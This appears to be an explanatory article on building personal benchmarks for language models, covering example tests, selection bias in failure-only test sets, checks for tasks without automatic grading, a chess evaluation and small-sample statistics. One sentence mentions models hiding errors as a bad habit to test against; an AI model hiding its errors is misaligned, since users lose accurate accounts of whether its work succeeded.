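Someone choosing a model for personal use needs only their own opinion, but has to try the models on enough tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, built a set of about 100 tests from past conversations with language models. One test, which Willison describes in *yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark*, asks the model to write a program that draws an American flag. The software runs the program, shows the picture to a second model and asks which country's flag it is. The test passes if the reply contains "United States" or "USA".

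ezyang, in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, recommends adding a task whenever a leading model fails it. In one example, a model had to turn a recording of a computer terminal into a series of text frames, but it didn't reproduce the original program's rules for when to start a new frame. A hint about those rules solved the problem. ezyang left the hint out of the test because a good model shouldn't need it.

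For changes to an existing project, ezyang suggests saving the code as it was before the request, so that a new model can start from the same point. A simpler version saves only the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong. This can test whether a new instruction stops a bad habit, such as hiding errors. It is less suitable for comparing models, because the saved conversation contains the earlier model's choices.

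A test set made only of one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose two models each fail 20% of a user's tasks, their failures are unrelated, and each model gets the same result every time it repeats a task. On a set of the first model's failures, the first would score zero and the second 80%, although they are equally good. To compare models, the user should choose tasks at random from all past work, including successes.

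Many everyday tasks have no automatic check. For a letter or a summary, the user can save the request, any attached documents, the version they finally used and a few requirements, such as "mentions the new deadline" or "fits on one page". A commenter on *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* advises writing the pass-or-fail test first and narrowing any task too vague to have one. Tone may be hard to test this way, so the user can also compare the answers side by side after someone else has removed the models' names.

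The chess post shows how a few trials can mislead. After OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did terribly in some casual games, its author expected to find that newer models had got worse at chess. But both did well in a more careful test, with one game against each model. The author suspects that asking them to play "blindfolded" had handicapped them in the earlier games. Even in the careful test, the best model depended on the criterion. o4-mini played the strongest moves but lost track of the game after 15 moves, while o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished without such errors but played less well.

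Twenty tasks is also a small sample. If one model solves 80% of a user's tasks and another 70%, and their results are independent, the worse model will win a 20-task test about 18% of the time and tie about 11% of the time. With 100 tasks, it would win about 4% of the time. A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that fails a quarter of a user's tasks will pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

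Testing many models makes lucky scores more likely. If five models all solve 80% of a user's tasks, the best score on a 20-task test will average about 90%. Before paying for a year's subscription, the user should run the winner and the current model on 20 fresh tasks, because the winner's luck on the first test is unlikely to repeat.
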